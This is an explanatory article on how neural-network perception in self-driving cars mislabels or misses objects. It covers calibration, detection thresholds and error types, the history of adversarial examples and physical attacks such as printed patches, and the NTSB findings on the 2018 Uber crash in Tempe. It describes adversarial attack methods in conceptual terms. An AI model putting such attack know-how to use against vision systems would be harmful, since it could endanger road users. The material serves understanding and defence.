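# How Neural Networks in Self-Driving Cars Mislabel or Miss What Is on the Road

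## How a self-driving car finds and labels objects, and the ways this can go wrong

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. To do this, the software must track where surrounding objects such as vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and barriers are, and how fast each is moving. The perception system produces this information, mostly using neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers collect images and sensor recordings that people have labelled, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs agree with the labels. The network learns what a bus looks like from these examples, not from rules written by developers.

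Networks trained this way now guide driverless taxis through city traffic. They also make errors that no person would make, and people describing these errors often confuse three different events: a network in a laboratory mislabels a photograph, a working car's perception system fails to report a pedestrian, or a car pulls out in front of a lorry despite perceiving everything correctly. These failures have separate causes, and a wrong label must pass through many other parts of the car's system before it can affect the steering.

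### From a camera frame to a driving decision

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses several kinds of sensor. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radar units for its sixth-generation system, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away. The cameras supply colour and fine detail, which the system needs for traffic lights and signs. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, so it measures distance directly and works in the dark. Radar uses radio waves to measure the speed of objects, and works better in rain and snow. Waymo (2026) describes what each sensor does in a post that is also an advertisement, but the physics is uncontroversial.

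In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) describe a test car that they drove through motorway roadworks in Germany. Each of its six cameras takes 20 pictures a second at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. That is about two million pixels per picture, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. The lidar on the roof also sweeps 20 times a second. Each sweep produces a point cloud, a set of positions in space where laser pulses hit something, up to 240 metres away. In the daytime recordings, trucks averaged 1,334 lidar points and pedestrians 51.

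An object detector first takes in the camera frame, the point cloud or both, and outputs a list of boxes. In a camera image, a box is a flat rectangle with a label and a confidence score. In three dimensions, it has a centre, a length, a width, a height and a heading. The labels come from a fixed set. Xie and colleagues use nine: car, van, bus, truck, trailer, cyclist, motorcycle, pedestrian and barrier. A detector trained on that list has no correct label for a loose horse. At some point the system must also merge the data from its different sensors, which engineers call sensor fusion. This is necessary because camera images are better for recognising a cyclist than for judging how far away the cyclist is, and the reverse is true of point clouds.

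Tracking then links the boxes in one frame to those in the next. A simple tracker predicts where each known object should be, looks for a new box near that spot, and assigns that box to the object. If a car's centre has moved 0.75 metres in the twentieth of a second between two frames, its speed is 15 metres a second, or 54 km/h. A tracker has to smooth its speed estimate over many frames, because a box whose position is off by ten centimetres in one frame could otherwise change the estimate by 2 metres a second.

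The software uses the tracks to predict where everyone will be over the next few seconds, and a planner picks a path and speed that keep the car clear of them. Errors in one step carry over into later steps. If the detector labels a pedestrian as a barrier, the software may well predict that the pedestrian will stay still.

Current cars do not follow this textbook arrangement strictly. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component of its model fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time into objects. A second component, a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together), handles rare scenes, such as a vehicle on fire next to lanes that are physically clear. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes trajectories, and a separate layer in the car checks the proposals. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026),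 a talk by the company's head of machine-learning platform, shows the same layout. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, says the vision-language component is close to what Tesla and the British company Wayve describe, and that the fusion component makes Waymo's system a hybrid.

Waymo trains all of this together, as in an "end-to-end" design, where a single network turns sensor data into driving actions, but its system still keeps an explicit list of objects. After a crash, investigators can check that list to see whether the pedestrian was on it. A missed detection and a bad decision would otherwise be hard to distinguish from outside.

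### Driver assistance and automated driving

The consequences of an error depend on whether a person has to watch the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) makes this distinction in its crash-reporting rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), using a scale from the engineering body SAE International. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system can control both at once. Both levels count as driver assistance, and the human must stay fully engaged throughout. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system.

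Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's taxis, nobody needs to be ready as long as the car stays within the conditions it was designed for. Level 5 would remove those conditions. A prototype counts as an automated driving system if its makers intend it to become one, even with a safety operator in the seat. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explains that features that only warn the driver are outside the scale because they do none of the driving.

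With driver assistance, the human driver is the backup, so a crash after a missed detection usually means that both the system and the driver failed. A Level 4 car has to catch its own errors because it doesn't rely on a driver to do so.

The distinction also affects which crashes are reported. Operators of automated driving systems must report crashes with as little as $1,000 of property damage, and some with less. Level 2 crashes must be reported only if they involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* adds that makers of Level 2 cars may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them, and that the agency does not adjust the counts for miles driven. Raw totals therefore don't show which group is safer.

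### Why a classifier always gives an answer

The simplest network for recognising things is a classifier: one image in, one label out, from a list that its developers fixed before training. Suppose the list is flamingo, school bus and dog. The last layer of the network computes a raw score for each label, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into shares. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give it in its usual form, where z₁ to z_K are the scores for K labels:

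pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

If the scores are 5 for flamingo, 2 for school bus and 1 for dog, their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives 94% for flamingo, 5% for school bus and 2% for dog, after rounding.

If the picture that produced these scores actually shows a fire hydrant, flamingo still gets 94%. The shares must add up to 100%, and the list has no entry for "none of these", so the full 100% is split among wrong labels. The formula also depends only on the gaps between scores. Subtracting 10 from each score, to get −5, −8 and −9, gives the same 94%. The figure measures how far flamingo leads the other two labels, so a high figure doesn't mean there is a flamingo in the picture.

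Even when a picture shows something on the network's list of labels, a confidence of 94% doesn't necessarily mean the network is right 94 times in 100. Engineers call a network calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 of every 100 predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct. Guo and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. A five-layer network of a 1998 design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that the cause is how networks are trained. Training penalises a network whenever it gives the correct label a probability below 100%, and the penalty grows as that probability falls. Once the network labels nearly every training image correctly, it can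 reduce the penalty further only by becoming more confident in those labels.

Temperature scaling is a simple fix for overconfidence. It divides every score by one constant, which engineers fit on images held out of training. With a constant of 2, the scores become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and the network's confidence in "flamingo" drops to 74%. The label stays the same because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest.

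Newer networks need less recalibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the most recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those that don't use convolutions, the small sliding filters that older image networks rely on. Their calibration also held up better on unfamiliar data. Neural networks are therefore not always overconfident, but overconfidence is still a common problem for detectors in unfamiliar conditions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of how detectors cope with new conditions, reports that their calibration often fails there, so that wrong detections get high scores and right ones get low scores. Temperature scaling requires labelled images from the same conditions, and engineers don't have these for a road nobody has recorded.

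*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of network can become almost certain of its answer on inputs very far from its training data. The units in these networks pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the scores are straight-line functions of the input. When almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, one score's lead over the others grows without limit, and confidence approaches 100%. In the flamingo example, doubling the scores to 10, 4 and 2 already raises confidence from 94% to 99.7%. Temperature scaling only delays this rise, and a rule that rejects low-confidence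 answers does not catch these inputs.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge a limit to their theorem: pixel values have a maximum, so no camera image can lie arbitrarily far from the training data. The theorem shows that nothing in the design of these networks forces confidence down on strange inputs, but it doesn't prove that any particular strange photograph will get a high score. As a remedy, the researchers trained the network to spread its confidence evenly over the labels when the input is noise, which also lowered its confidence on unrelated photographs.

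An alternative is to add the missing label. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that an extra class of a suitable form will outweigh the original ones far from the training data. The proof does not show whether this class would catch an overturned lorry, which is unusual but not infinitely far from the training data. Some confident errors also occur very close to the training data. In a 2013 example, a network labelled a photograph of a temple as a bird after changes too small for people to notice.

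### Boxes, overlap and empty road

A self-driving car needs more than a classifier, because a street scene contains dozens of things and whether to brake depends on where they are. An object detector therefore locates objects as well as naming them. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) describes how the usual designs do this. The network computes an "objectness" score for each of many small patches of the image, indicating whether any object is there. Each patch with a high enough score produces a box and a label. Neighbouring patches often respond to the same car, so a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that largely overlap it.

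Unlike a plain classifier, a detector can thus report no object. During training, everything outside the labelled boxes counts as background, and the finished detector attaches no probability to the areas where it reports no object. The planner might receive a figure of 82% for a pedestrian on the pavement but no figure for the stretch of lane that the car is about to enter. Riedlinger and colleagues built a detector that does compute the probability that a given area is free. They report good calibration and accuracy comparable to that of standard detectors, but they do not claim to beat those detectors, which have had years of refinement.

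The standard way to judge a detector's box is to compute its intersection over union with the true box. This is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If the true box around a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 50 pixels to the right, the boxes share 10,000 of the 30,000 pixels they cover together, so the score is 1/3.

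- Shared area: 50 × 200 = 10,000 pixels
- Total area: 20,000 + 20,000 − 10,000 = 30,000 pixels, since the shared part counts only once
- Overlap: 10,000 / 30,000, or one third

A box usually needs a score of at least 0.5 to pass, so this box fails even though half of it lies on target. A box of this width could be at most 33 pixels off to the side and still pass. The 0.5 threshold is a convention for comparing detectors and isn't based on how accurately a car must locate someone to steer around them.

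### Trading missed objects for phantoms

Detectors produce many more candidate boxes than they report, and pass on to the rest of the system only those whose confidence scores meet a threshold. For example, a frame might have five road users and eight candidate boxes. The boxes on the road users score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20. The other three, which lie on a shadow, a reflection and a signpost, score 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10.

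| Threshold | Boxes reported | Road users missed | Phantom detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

No setting gets everything right, because the shadow scores higher than two real road users. Researchers summarise such results with precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector found. In the table, precision falls from 100% to 80% to 71% while recall rises from 60% to 80% to 100%.

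In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured the trade-off between missed objects and false alarms in a widely used camera detector, YOLOv8x. A threshold set on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects missed 28 to 36% at night. Lowering the threshold for night images brought misses back to 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The problem would be smaller in a working car, because this was a general-purpose detector that had not been retrained for the road, processed each image separately, and had no lidar to check against. A tracker can fairly easily discard a false detection that appears in only one frame. Still, the experiment shows that a threshold that works on clear days can be badly wrong at night, even when the network hasn't changed.

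Taylor and colleagues also give a rule for choosing the cutoff. Let λ be the number of false alarms one would accept to avoid a single miss, and let p be the probability that a box contains a real object. Dropping the box has an expected loss of λ × p, and keeping it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Keeping it is better when p is at least 1 / (1 + λ). Someone who would accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss should therefore keep every box with a probability of 10% or more. The rule requires p to be a real probability, and raw confidence scores often are not, so Taylor and colleagues estimate p with a separate model, which they fit to the detector's outputs on labelled road images.

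### The kinds of error

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) uses the overlap test to sort a detector's mistakes. A box that overlaps a real object by at least 0.5 but has the wrong label is a classification error. A box with the right label but an overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 is a localisation error, such as the shifted pedestrian box. If the overlap is below 0.1, the detector has reported an object where there is only background. There are separate categories for duplicates, missed objects, and boxes with both the wrong label and the wrong position.

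Self-driving cars locate objects in metres rather than pixels, so Xie and colleagues adapted the scheme to three dimensions. A detection within 2 metres of a real object counts as a match, which is correct if the label is right and a labelling error if it is wrong. An unmatched detection is a location error if an object of the reported class lies within 4 metres, and a phantom otherwise. Any real object left over is a miss.

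Both schemes judge one moment at a time. *TIVE* (2022), a later toolbox for video, classes TIDE as an image-level tool and sets out to fill the gap. For driving the gap is serious, because speed and direction come from tracking. A perception system can detect an object in every frame and still lose its history, as happened before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Six kinds of error cover most of what goes wrong. Take a cyclist who is crossing the road ahead:

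| Error | What the perception system reports |
|---|---|
| Wrong label (misclassification) | A pedestrian, where the cyclist is |
| Wrong place | A cyclist, three metres from the real one |
| Missed detection | Nothing |
| Phantom detection | Another cyclist, on an empty stretch of road |
| Duplicate | Two cyclists in the same spot |
| Lost track | The cyclist, as a new object with no past path or speed |

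The borders between these categories depend partly on convention. If the required overlap were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the shifted pedestrian box would count as correct.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to study how much each kind of error matters on the road. Their simulated car had to cross a junction where five other vehicles had right of way. In 9,661 of 18,356 runs, they corrupted the perception data sent to the driving software but left the software itself unchanged. Missed vehicles, blind regions, positions rotated by a fixed angle, phantom vehicles and delays all significantly raised the odds of a collision. The delays were about 0.29 and 0.58 seconds, in which a vehicle at 54 km/h covers 4 to 9 metres. Misjudging how far the other vehicles were from the junction reduced the safety margin but did not significantly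 increase collisions.

The simulations covered one junction with one control program and no real neural network, so the ranking may not carry over to other roads. The result for phantom vehicles still matters, because they caused collisions in these simulations. Taylor and colleagues treat a false alarm as something that may cause an unnecessary slowdown, which is the usual reason for setting thresholds low.

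## 2013 to 2015: a temple labelled as a bird, and the discovery of adversarial examples

The example of the temple and the bird probably comes from *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, which Christian Szegedy of Google and colleagues published in 2013. They tested AlexNet, the classifier that had won the 2012 contest based on ImageNet, a database of millions of hand-labelled photographs. Their best-known figure, partly reproduced in O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, shows each original photograph, the change they made, and the altered copy. AlexNet labelled every original correctly and every altered copy "ostrich, Struthio camelus", although a person sees no difference. The researchers stated that they had picked the examples at random.

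Later accounts do not settle whether a temple was among those photographs. Fleck, in *Neural Nets 5*, counts six types of image, and a slide by Furon (2024) names three of them: a loudspeaker, a school bus and a Pekinese dog. Two popular articles, TWIML's *Putting the Adversarial in Adversarial* and HackerNoon's *Featured*, show a temple that is labelled an ostrich after a small change to the image, but neither credits the picture. Szegedy's figure is the most likely origin because it uses the same label, though someone repeating the experiment might well have chosen the ostrich again. One version of the story gives the label as "flamingo" instead of the documented "ostrich", but it has no traceable source.

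### Finding the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues gave these altered images the name adversarial examples. Call the photograph x, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the label that the network gives it. Pick any wrong label l. The task is then to find the smallest change r for which

f(x + r) = l

while every value in x + r stays between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid picture.

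No formula gives r directly, so a computer has to search for it. It runs the photograph through the network and measures how far the output is from "ostrich". It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a slight increase in each pixel value would affect that distance. This calculation, called backpropagation, is also the basis of training, where it is used to adjust the network's numbers instead of the picture. Here, the computer changes the pixels in small steps that reduce the distance, until the label changes. Szegedy and colleagues added a penalty for large changes and varied its weight, which kept r close to the smallest change that works.

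To measure the size of a change, they squared the difference in each pixel value, averaged the squares and took the square root. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 photographs was about 0.0065, which is less than two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Small networks that read handwritten digits needed larger changes. A change of 0.063 reduced the accuracy of one of them to zero.

Random noise did much less damage. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides from a November 2014 reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, the speaker pointed out that digits with considerably more random noise still got the right label 51% of the time. The harm therefore depended on the pattern of the change as well as its size.

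The altered images also fooled networks other than the one used to make them, including some with a different design or different training data. Researchers call this transfer, and it happened far more often than random noise would explain. In the digit experiments, between 2% and 87% of the images made for one network also fooled another, with the highest rate between two nearly identical classifiers. Transfer matters for security because an attacker without access to a company's network can build a substitute, attack that, and hope the same images fool the company's network.

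### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. This was nearly the opposite of one early suspicion, that the networks are so complicated that their outputs jump unpredictably between training examples.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It has 1,000 inputs, and its weights, some positive and some negative, have an average size of 0.1. An attacker can change each input by at most 0.01. To lower the score, the attacker decreases the inputs with positive weights and increases those with negative weights.

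- Effect of one input: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- Effect of all 1,000 inputs: 1,000 × 0.001 = 1

Each change is tiny, but they all lower the correct label's score. If that score starts 0.5 above its only rival's, the softmax formula gives the correct label 62% of the confidence. After the score falls by 1, the correct label has 38% and the network chooses the rival.

Random noise of the same size would raise some contributions and lower others, so most of the effect would cancel out. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.1, the typical shift is 0.001 times the square root of 1,000, or about 0.03. The attacker's advantage grows with the size of the image. With 100,000 inputs, fewer than the pixel values AlexNet takes in, the deliberate shift would be 100 and the random one about 0.3. Real networks have many layers and different weights, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism, but they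 explain why noise was so much less harmful than a calculated change.

The theory led to a fast attack. If a network behaves almost like a weighted sum for images similar to a photograph, an attacker can skip the long search, run backpropagation once, and move every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, whichever increases the network's error. Goodfellow and colleagues did this to a photograph that a network had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The network labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

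Classifiers with no hidden layers have the same weakness, which supports the linear account and shows that the weakness doesn't require depth. Szegedy's team had already found it in such classifiers, and *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* demonstrates it on photographs.

The Carnegie Mellon discussion, held a month before Goodfellow's paper appeared, produced two other ideas. One participant, David Choi, suggested that the cause might be geometry. In a space with very many dimensions, most of the volume of any solid region lies close to its surface, so most images would lie close to a border between labels. The speaker suggested that even ten million training images leave large gaps around each one. Training rewards a network for correctly labelling images like those in the collection, but not for correctly labelling images a tiny distance away from them. Both ideas are compatible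 with the linear account, which describes how a score changes but doesn't explain why training leaves the borders where they are.

### Confident labels for meaningless patterns

Szegedy's team had looked for the smallest change that alters an image's label. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (December 2014), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune instead studied how far an image can depart from anything recognisable and still get a confident label.

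They mostly used evolutionary algorithms, which imitate natural selection. The computer generated a set of images, kept those that received the network's highest confidence scores for a label such as "cheetah", made slightly altered copies, and repeated the process. In one version, it altered the pixels directly, and the results looked like television static. In another, it altered a small program that drew the image, which produced more regular shapes, such as wavy lines. AlexNet labelled images of both kinds as familiar objects with at least 99.6% confidence. Networks trained on handwritten digits gave confidence scores of at least 99.9% to patterns that no person would read as a number.

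A classifier always gives some label, but that doesn't explain why these networks gave almost all of their confidence to a single one. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the digit networks with an extra class for the nonsense images, and the networks learned to recognise those images. The evolutionary algorithm then produced new nonsense images that fooled the retrained networks, and it could still do so after many rounds of retraining.

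These images could also fool other networks, even through a camera. Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, pointed a phone app at the wavy lines that Clune's network had labelled a starfish. He told David Berreby for Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015) that the app's network also reported a starfish, even though the lighting and angle were different and the surrounding paper was in view. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that at least one of these patterns did not depend on exact pixel values. Clune thought the networks "all kind of agree what a school bus looks like", but that they count many things as school buses that no person would.

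The two experiments suggest that networks and people sort images into categories very differently. A network can change its label for an image after an alteration too small for people to see, and it can keep the same label after one that makes the image unrecognizable to them.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because researchers could run thousands of candidate images through AlexNet and read its confidence each time, which nobody can do with a person. The Carnegie Mellon speaker raised this objection and mentioned a 1984 experiment in which macaque nerve cells that respond to faces also responded to some faces with rearranged features. A long enough search might find strange images that excite those cells strongly. Google DeepMind (2024) later found some similarity between human and machine responses to adversarial images.

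### Fragile patterns that do predict the label

For several years, most researchers thought adversarial examples were a defect that arose because the network had learned something meaningless, and that better training would remove it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT challenged this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that correlate with the label, in new photographs as well as in the training set. A network trained only to get labels right will use these patterns because they help. They are also fragile, so an attacker can change them without altering the shape of the object in the photograph.

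Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored the altered image under that label. A picture of a dog might be stored under "cat", for example, so to a person the new collection looks mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

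The new network got 63% right when the team had chosen the wrong labels at random. If the alterations had been meaningless, it should have done no better than the 10% expected from guessing. In a stricter version, the team moved every category to the next one on the list, so that all dogs were labelled as the same other animal. A network that relied on visible shapes would then have scored below chance, because the shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 44% right. Only the faint alterations held helpful information about the true categories, so some of those patterns must occur in real photographs.

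The online journal Distill published a set of replies later that year. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples designed not to transfer to other networks. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these, the new network learned nothing useful. Some adversarial examples are therefore defects of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and replied that it fitted their theory, in which examples should transfer only if they exploit real patterns that other networks also learn, rather than one network's quirks. Their paper therefore supports the claim that many adversarial examples are features, which is narrower than the claim in its title.

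Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks objected to the field's priorities. They argued that if networks depend on fragile patterns, ordinary disturbances such as blur and fog should damage those patterns too, and that researchers should study these disturbances as well as attacks. Their reply is the more useful one for driving, because cars encounter fog far more often than attacks.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner writes in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* that recent experiments suggest networks may detect features that are useful for prediction but that people can't make sense of. If so, the network that labelled the altered image an ostrich may have responded to a pattern that was present in the image and that does tend to occur in photographs of ostriches. The label is still wrong, because the pattern can also occur in an image with no ostrich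 in it.

### Defences

The obvious defence, known as adversarial training, is to train the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Szegedy's team found that this helped, but their search for examples was too slow to repeat throughout training. Goodfellow's one-step method was fast enough, and later researchers used stronger attacks with several steps.

Many other defences failed soon after publication. Keeping the network secret is unreliable, according to HackerNoon, because secrets leak and some attacks work on networks that the attacker has never seen. Other defences disrupt the backward calculation so that the attacker can't work out which way to move the pixels. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently accepted defences and found that seven relied on this effect. They defeated six of those completely and one partly by estimating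 the direction in other ways. The defences had only made the small harmful changes harder to find. Slides from CS 182, a 2021 university course, describe obvious fixes as helpful but not bulletproof.

Adversarial training has made steady progress, at least on small images. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that their best network labelled 74% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under a strong set of attacks, three points more than the previous record. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Without an attack, the best classifiers label nearly all of these images correctly. The team predicted that larger networks and more data would slowly raise accuracy under attack towards 90%, but not beyond it. They also estimated that people would label only about 90% of the attacked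 images correctly, about 16 points more than the network, because some alterations make a tiny picture look like something else.

These figures apply to one type of change, within a fixed limit. A network trained to withstand slight changes to every pixel may still fail when someone changes a few pixels a lot. Theorists are still studying why the weakness is so widespread. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats it as a property of most convolutional networks, the family that includes AlexNet, rather than a fault of particular models.

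### From an altered photograph to a road

AlexNet classified single photographs. It did not locate objects, compare successive frames or check its answers against lidar, and its output controlled nothing. In a car, an ostrich label would have to persist through tracking and sensor fusion to affect driving. Even then, the planner might respond correctly, because a car should also brake for a large bird. Nobody has shown that the altered temple, or any other photograph in Szegedy's figure, would have affected a vehicle's behaviour.

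The error was also deliberate, caused by a change that a computer calculated for one photograph and one network. O'Reilly explains that this kind of attack requires access to the digital image before the network receives it. That access is easy to get on a website that accepts uploads. In a car, an attacker would have to tamper with the data between the camera and the computer, and someone able to do that could probably cause trouble by simpler means.

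An attacker without such access has to change the scene itself, and the change must work at different distances, at different angles and in different lighting. OpenAI produced a picture of a kitten that a network labelled as a desktop computer even after the picture was rotated or zoomed. HackerNoon's article reports that the more such transformations the OpenAI team required a change to withstand, the harder it was to find a small one that worked. Most physical attacks therefore use visible changes. Fleck shows one example in which a conspicuous printed pattern beside a banana leads a classifier to label the banana a toaster. In another, from 2019, a pattern placed on a person causes a detector to miss that person while it still detects the one next to them. The second example is closer to driving because the error is a missed pedestrian. Altered road signs rely on the same principle.

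HackerNoon's article imagines a person who is right 96% of the time and a network that is right 98% of the time, and questions whether it matters that the network fails on cases people would find easy. How much this matters for safety depends on whether someone is trying to cause the errors. When errors are accidental, their frequency and harm matter more than whether a person would have avoided them. But an attacker can choose the inputs on which the network fails, so high average accuracy offers little protection.

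Clune also worried about accidents. He told Nautilus in 2015 that even one school bus labelled as a rugby shirt would be too many, "especially if you happen to be in the self-driving bus". The fooling images seemed unlikely to arise by chance, though some researchers expected a few to. The experiments of 2013 to 2015 could not measure how often such failures would occur by chance, because in every case the researchers had deliberately searched for them.

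## 2016 to 2019: the first fatal crashes and what investigators found in the logs

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its perception system variously labelled her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, never as a pedestrian.

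The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, obtained the car's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists each change in the system's label for Herzberg and in her predicted path. Investigators had less to examine from three fatal Tesla crashes in the same period.

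### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was travelling north at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a lit road with a 45 mph limit. One operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if needed. Herzberg walked from the median, on the car's left, towards the right side of the road, at a place with no crosswalk.

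| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
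| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) | – |

The software used the label "other" for unknown objects. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it did not predict that Herzberg would enter the car's path.

Darkness doesn't explain this well, because lidar supplies its own light. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact, but people could see much further along that road than the recording suggests. Four days later, at about the same hour, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards a colleague who stood at the edge of the road in dark clothes with a bicycle. The officer could see her from 637 feet (194 metres) away, though knowing that someone would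 be there must have helped.

### How a new label erased her movement

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, explains how Uber's software predicted where things would go.

1. The perception system gave each object a label, and most labels came with a goal. The software generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane.
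2. While the label stayed the same, the software also used the object's earlier positions, which show its speed and direction.
3. When the label changed, the software stopped using those earlier positions and treated the object as new. One position gives no speed, so the software usually predicted that the object would stay where it was.
4. An object labelled "other" got no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

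At a typical walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, Herzberg would have moved about 5 metres sideways between the first lidar detection and the moment the software placed her partly in the car's lane. That is more than a lane's width on that road. Her positions alone would have shown that something was crossing, even if the software could not classify it.

The lost history is the best-known part of the explanation, but it can't explain everything. The label stayed "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, so the software had up to a second of movement to use, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the lane to the left. The assumption that bicycles follow lanes apparently outweighed the evidence that this one was moving across them. The NTSB does not analyse that second separately, and it cautions that the predictions depended on more factors than its table lists.

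Uber's software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because its design did not include jaywalking as something a pedestrian might intend. It could still predict that a pedestrian would cross, but only from their observed movement, and only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

The NTSB does not clearly explain why the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. In one passage, it attributes the failure to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which makes it sound as if the software could recognise people only at crosswalks. Elsewhere in the report, investigators say only that the system could identify pedestrians but did not account for them crossing outside crosswalks. The bicycle may have contributed, since a person walking beside one has the outline of neither an ordinary pedestrian nor a cyclist, but the published evidence doesn't settle this.

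*NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, a commentary on the agency's preliminary findings, calls the crash a failure of perception and planning. It also notes that cars commonly label an object "unknown" when they first detect it at a distance. A system should therefore allow for labels that change as an object gets closer. In Uber's design, each routine change of label also made the system lose its information about how the object was moving.

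### Was there room to stop?

The car had plenty of room to stop when it first detected Herzberg. Its speed varied slightly over the last 5.6 seconds but was about 43 mph, or 19.2 metres a second. Braking at 6 m/s², which is firm but below the software's limit of 7 m/s², cuts the speed by 6 metres a second every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate.

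- Distance at first detection: 19.2 × 5.6 = 108 metres
- Braking distance: 19.2² / (2 × 6) = 31 metres
- Distance covered in a reaction time of 1.5 seconds: 19.2 × 1.5 = 29 metres

Even with that reaction time, the car could have stopped with 48 metres to spare. The NTSB's estimate of the distance at first detection is similar, at about 350 feet (107 metres). With no reaction time, the car had to start braking at 6 m/s² at least 1.6 seconds before the impact to stop in time. At that point, the software still predicted that the "bicycle" would continue along the next lane.

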